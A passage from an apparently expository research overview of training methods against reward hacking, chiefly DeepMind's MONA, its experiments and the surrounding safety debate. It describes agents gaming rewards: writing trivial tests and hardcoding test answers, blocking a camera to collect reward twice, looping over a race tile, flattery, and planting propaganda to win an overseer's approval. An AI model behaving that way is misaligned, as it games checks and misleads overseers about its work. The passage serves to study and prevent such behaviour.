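A per-turn limit prevents sudden changes of behaviour, but the total change it allows grows with the number of turns. Even in a single turn, a limit of 0.1 nats lets an agent raise an action's probability from one in a million to about 1%. A per-turn limit would have stopped the silent teacher from switching at once, but it might not have stopped a gradual switch, because each silent reply makes the next one use less of the allowance.

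A per-episode limit keeps the total fixed however many turns the task takes, but lets the agent use all of it on one decision. Because the sum rule gives an average, the agent can also concentrate its selection in rare situations. If a situation arises in 1% of episodes, an average limit of 5 nats allows 500 nats in those episodes. Cohen and colleagues prevent this by applying their limit to the worst case over everything the agent might observe. A per-episode limit also assumes that nothing carries over between episodes. If an agent leaves files that it reads in later episodes, its selection can accumulate across episodes.

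These limits bound the reward an agent can gain only if extreme rewards are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. If the chance of a reward above x is 1/x², then raising the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. If those huge rewards are errors in the score, the agent scores far higher but achieves nothing more. For normally distributed rewards, the same divergence would allow a gain of less than 0.02 standard deviations.

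Kwa and colleagues found no sign of this in the two reward models they examined. They searched for inputs with extreme scores and calculated that using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The problem cannot arise when the reward is bounded, as it is for a coding agent that earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can still pass the tests without fixing the bug.

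A lifetime limit is the only one of the three that holds however long the agent runs, but it protects people only as well as the reference policy represents them. It is also hard to combine with useful work. An agent that needs one nat of steering per episode would use up a lifetime limit of 20 nats in 20 episodes, and would then have to behave exactly like the unsteered model.

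## Limiting an agent by training it on short-horizon reward

Some researchers favour short-horizon training because it limits what an agent can learn. They worry about reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests could write easy ones and then pass them with poor code. A limit on KL divergence guards against this, but it restricts unusual behaviour even when that behaviour is harmless. With a short training horizon, the agent gets no credit for later reward, so it doesn't learn to prefer easy tests, which increase its reward only later.

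In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets exploits that need at least two steps to earn a high return.

### How MONA works

MONA trains an agent to choose the action a, in state s, with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval, which replaces the later reward that ordinary reinforcement learning would count. A step is a whole turn for a language agent and one move for an agent on a grid.

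The overseer has to base approval on their own judgement of an action, not on what happened after it. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between A, which gives a reward of 1 at once, and B, which leads to a choice between 4 and 0. If the overseer knows about the option worth 4, they approve of B and the agent learns to take it. If they expect nothing good after B, they withhold approval, so the agent takes A and gets 1. In that case, the overseer's ignorance makes the agent miss a good plan if the 4 is a legitimate reward, but keeps it away from an exploit that nobody had thought to forbid if the 4 comes from fooling a sensor.

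An agent trained this way can still outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In the example, even if approval is based on an expert who chooses at random, the agent prefers B and then takes the option worth 4. If approval equals the future reward of the best possible policy, the agent's policy is also the best possible.

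The main theorem about MONA concerns what the agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the things it affects, and from those things to the rewards used in training. The agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to one of those rewards. Under ordinary training, these paths run through every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, they reach only the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval for that action. The agent therefore has no incentive to arrange later states to earn more reward, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

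The theorem follows directly from the diagram, so it holds only if nothing that happens later in the episode affects the approval.

### Easy tests, loans and a blocked camera

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, on short programming problems. In its first turn, the agent wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the model graded them for validity and correctness. The grading instructions did not mention how much of the problem the tests covered. In its second turn, the agent wrote the code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also counted towards the tests.

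After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, one agent tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The ordinary agents earned more reward than the MONA agents, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

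Suppose the reference policy writes trivial tests 5% of the time, the grader scores trivial and thorough tests equally, and the agent's code passes all the trivial tests but 60% of the thorough ones. Whole-episode tilting with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of trivial tests by e⁴, or about 55, and raises their share to 74%. Tilting each turn on its own score leaves their share at 5%.

In this picture, MONA adds no pressure towards trivial tests, but it doesn't discourage them either. Daniel Filan pressed this point in an interview with David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers (Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). Lindner thought the grader had probably favoured more comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that the model had little tendency to write trivial ones in the first place. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.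 The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training created the exploit, but MONA's good result also depended on the grader and the reference policy.

The second experiment used simulated loan applications, with five training runs per method. The agent summarised each application in one turn and decided whether to accept it in the next. The ordinary agent's decisions came to depend on the applicant's nationality, and the MONA agent's did not.

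The third experiment tested longer episodes in a simpler setting. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid had up to 50 moves to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes into the hole. Approval came from the expected reward of a policy that pushed in only one box. That policy gained nothing from a blocked camera, so the approval gave no credit for blocking it.

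Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon, the number of moves over which the agent adds up rewards. With accurate approval and a horizon of one move, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions. Random errors in the approval made agents with very short horizons incompetent, but a somewhat longer horizon restored good behaviour without the agent blocking the camera. Lindner told Filan that a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 moves worked with noisy approval and that noise did less damage than he had expected.

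The range of safe horizons depended on the exploit. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it could use a longer horizon without discovering the trick. Developers usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit takes, so they would have to guess conservatively.

MONA could also remove an exploit that an agent had already learned. The researchers used MONA to retrain a small neural network that always blocked the camera, and the network learned to push in a single box in about as many training steps as a new network needed. This suggests that MONA works by changing which behavior training rewards, as well as by keeping agents from finding exploits.

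### When approval depends on outcomes

A developer might try to improve approval by checking what an action leads to. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each episode after the agent's first turn, and used the reward for the copy's decision as approval for that turn. The agent still optimised one turn at a time, but its decisions depended on nationality again. The theorem no longer applied because approval for the first turn now depended on the later reward.

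This result rules out the usual way of training a value estimate, which is to fit it to rollouts. An estimate trained that way is high for actions that lead to high reward, including through an exploit. The overseer's forecast is safer because it leaves out ways of earning reward that the overseer doesn't foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to produce approval, running roughly from the safest to the least safe:

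| Source of approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be | Rules out plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
| A forecast by a prediction market or research team | Forecasters may expect an exploit to pay off without saying that it is an exploit |
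| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any exploit that works in the simulator |
| The actual result | The same incentives as ordinary training |

The main language-model experiments used the second kind. The researchers left it to later work to find out which kind best balances safety and performance.

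As a first step, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval in the camera task with learned approval. One classifier predicted the probability of the intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of the exploit, and approval was the difference between the two probabilities. The table compares the best run with calibrated classifiers to results from the data released with MONA.

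| Training | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval avoided the exploit, but it could hardly push a box and seldom completed the task, so it had little chance to exploit anything. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's settings had a single run. More training might have produced a competent agent or brought the exploit back. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, but it does show how much of MONA's success in this task depended on ideal approval.

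### The argument of 2020

Safety researchers had debated short-sighted training well before these experiments. In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that it makes agents harder to train without clearly making them safer.

His first point was that an agent trained on short-horizon reward may still plan over long horizons. Suppose the overseer's approval of each action equals that action's optimal value. To choose well, the agent has to work out which action has the highest value, and that may take the same planning as maximising the return. Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed.

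Ngo also showed that any approval function can be converted into an ordinary reward with the same best policy. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, the equivalent reward is

M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum covers the actions a′ available there, and γ is the discount factor. In the A/B example, suppose the overseer gives A an approval of 1, B an approval of 4, and the two later options approvals of 4 and 0. With γ = 1, the converted reward is 1 for A and 4 − 4 = 0 for B, followed by 4 or 0. These are the task's original rewards. Ngo concluded that if an approval function is safe, an equally safe reward function exists, as long as the agent cannot interfere with the training process.

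Shah accepted the conversion but thought that mistakes in approval were less dangerous than mistakes in reward. If a faulty reward makes one distant state look extremely valuable, an agent trained on the return learns to reach that state from wherever it is, and may gather resources or influence to do so. If an overseer mistakenly approves of one action, a short-sighted agent takes that action when it can but doesn't learn to seek out chances to take it. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle for points without finishing the race. A person judging each move would not have approved of this.

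Ngo replied that a small mistake in how an overseer judges actions can affect many actions. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve. An overseer who cannot predict the book in that much detail avoids this problem, but also cannot reward legitimate plans that depend on such details.

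Alex Turner, another safety researcher, doubted that many separate approvals would add up to a dangerous policy. If an exploit takes ten preparatory steps, and the overseer has an independent 0.1 probability of wrongly approving each one, it will approve all ten about once in ten billion attempts. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because the overseer judges every step by the same predicted outcome. If there is a 0.1 probability that one mistaken prediction leads the overseer to approve all ten steps, the exploit gets through about once in ten attempts.

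Turner also argued that the conversion proves little about danger. Even an approval function that assigns random numbers to actions has an equivalent reward, but there is no reason to expect the resulting agent to seek power. He later said that he had been thinking of short-sighted reasoning, while Ngo was discussing short-sighted training.

### What the MONA results say about each argument

The experiments measured only what MONA agents did, so they don't show whether the agents think ahead. The results are consistent with Ngo's first point, since a MONA agent could plan an entire exploit and still gain nothing in training by starting it.

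They do reveal a gap between Ngo's conversion and actual training. The ordinary agents in the test-writing task maximised the plain sum of the two scores, not the converted reward, so their failure doesn't contradict Ngo. But the converted reward might not have helped. It would subtract from the test-writing score the highest score that any code could then achieve. Apart from the length penalty, that maximum is the same for trivial and thorough tests, because perfect code passes any set of correct tests. A model that often writes faulty code would therefore still gain from making its tests easy. The conversion preserves the best policy for an agent that always acts optimally, but an imperfect agent can have different incentives under the two kinds of training.

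The evidence partly supports Shah's claim about small mistakes. Random errors in approval were fairly harmless in the camera task, although very noisy approval led to more exploits than no approval at all. Lindner called random noise a benign error and expected systematic bias to be a bigger problem. The rollout experiment had such a bias, since the approval consistently favoured summaries that led to high reward, regardless of why they did.

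That experiment also helps explain the disagreement between Turner and Ngo. When approval for the first turn came from a separate judgement, it did not combine with the later reward to produce the exploit, but the exploit returned when approval was based on the final outcome, as in Ngo's argument. Both language-model tasks had only one preparatory turn, though, so they don't test whether mistaken approvals would consistently favour the same exploit over ten or fifty turns.

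Lindner conceded to Filan that a manipulative policy like the one in Ngo's novel example could be optimal under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because each preparatory step would have to look better to the overseer than an honest alternative. Filan pointed out that this safeguard could fail when the overseer correctly foresees a good result but not the bad way it comes about. For example, an agent might hand the task to another program that optimises for the stated goal. The overseer approves because it can predict that the program will meet the goal, but it can't predict what the program will do along the way. Lindner agreed that designers of approval would have to avoid such cases, and said his team had no general method for doing so.

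### Where the foresight comes from

Another objection is that useful long-term work needs far-sighted reasoning somewhere. If the agent isn't trained on later results, the overseer has to predict them, and Ngo thought this would put short-sighted training at a serious disadvantage. An overseer who gives approval has to judge an email when the agent sends it, while one who rewards results can wait for the reply. Training a Go program on approval would require an overseer who understood the merits of each move.

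Shah replied that somebody has to predict distant results in any case, because nobody can wait a hundred years to grade an action. He preferred to have an overseer do this, perhaps a person assisted by several AI systems, rather than an agent whose aims are uncertain. In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger suggested training an agent to imitate a trusted overseer. The overseer may think far ahead when choosing an action, but training scores only how closely the agent matches that action, so nobody has to predict the consequences of the agent's own choices. Lindner replied, in the interview with Filan, that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. He often recognises as excellent a student's research proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

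The MONA experiments fit the objection quite well. In the camera task, the foresight came from a policy that the researchers had trained over the full length of the task on a correct reward, which an agent's developers would not normally have. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task. In the language-model tasks, much of the foresight came from the reference policy. The loan agent included useful facts in its summary even though no part of the training rewarded it for doing so. Lindner pointed out that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat almost everything. None of the experiments tested whether an overseer could guide an agent through a long task that the overseer could not do alone.

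Even a capable overseer has to decide how much to learn about a plan. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, illustrates the dilemma with Ngo's novel. An overseer who reads the novel's propaganda may fall for it, while one who doesn't is worse at predicting the book's effects. If the overseer rejects whatever is unclear, the agent can take only actions with obvious, immediate benefits.

The same essay questions whether short-sighted reasoning would be safe even if developers could produce it. It describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But the agent might reason that its earlier copies think exactly as it does. If they all press, each loses 9 points overall, and if none does, each gets 0. So it may leave the button alone, as if it cared about the future. The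 argument applies to agents that reason this way about copies of themselves, and the MONA experiments don't test it.

Approval for long-term plans may also shape a model's goals. In a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode. His argument covers short episodes if the training aims to produce long-term optimisation, and MONA's far-sighted approval could have that effect. MONA removes one incentive for multi-step exploits, but a model trained with it could still develop long-term goals of its own.

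### Safety against performance

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Flattery is another example, because a single response can win approval by telling users what they want to hear. If a developer combined the test-writing and coding turns into one step, MONA would reward trivial tests just as ordinary training does.

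Shorter steps leave less room for exploits, but they require more approvals and give the agent less freedom to find good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner's similar rule is that a step should be as long as possible without letting the agent do catastrophic damage or set up a plan that people could not undo.

Some exploits take very few steps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language agents on a text version of a boat race that rewards crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, stepped back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned the same behavior through reinforcement learning. The loop takes only two moves, so even a horizon of a few moves would include its full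 reward. Approval based on progress around the track might prevent it, as Shah suggested for the original boat race, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test that.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA changes incentives only in its own stage of training, another limit that GPT-5-mini's behaviour illustrates. A model that already tends to exploit rewards, or has a character that leads it to do so, may continue to exploit them in situations this training doesn't cover.

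Adjusting the horizon also does not reliably trade safety against performance. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that counts two rewards compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path again. Similarly, a short-sighted agent can begin an exploit because the first stage happens to give a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits, but because of it they could not prove that a short horizon rules out any particular class of exploit.

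How much performance this restriction sacrifices depends on whether the reward can be trusted. In the programming task the reward was flawed, and MONA agents wrote better code while earning less reward. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so the same restriction could only make a Go program worse. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with Move 37, which turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty finding it, because human overseers did not foresee its value. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, was less sure. Professional players took the move seriously once they saw it, so a strong panel might have approved it. He proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's judgement and measuring how far it could surpass that amateur, to estimate how much performance is lost by relying on an overseer's foresight.

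Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' exploits. They intended it for more capable agents, whose exploits overseers might no longer recognise. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to test MONA on realistic agents but had not managed to, partly because the models available when the project began were too weak to explore useful strategies.
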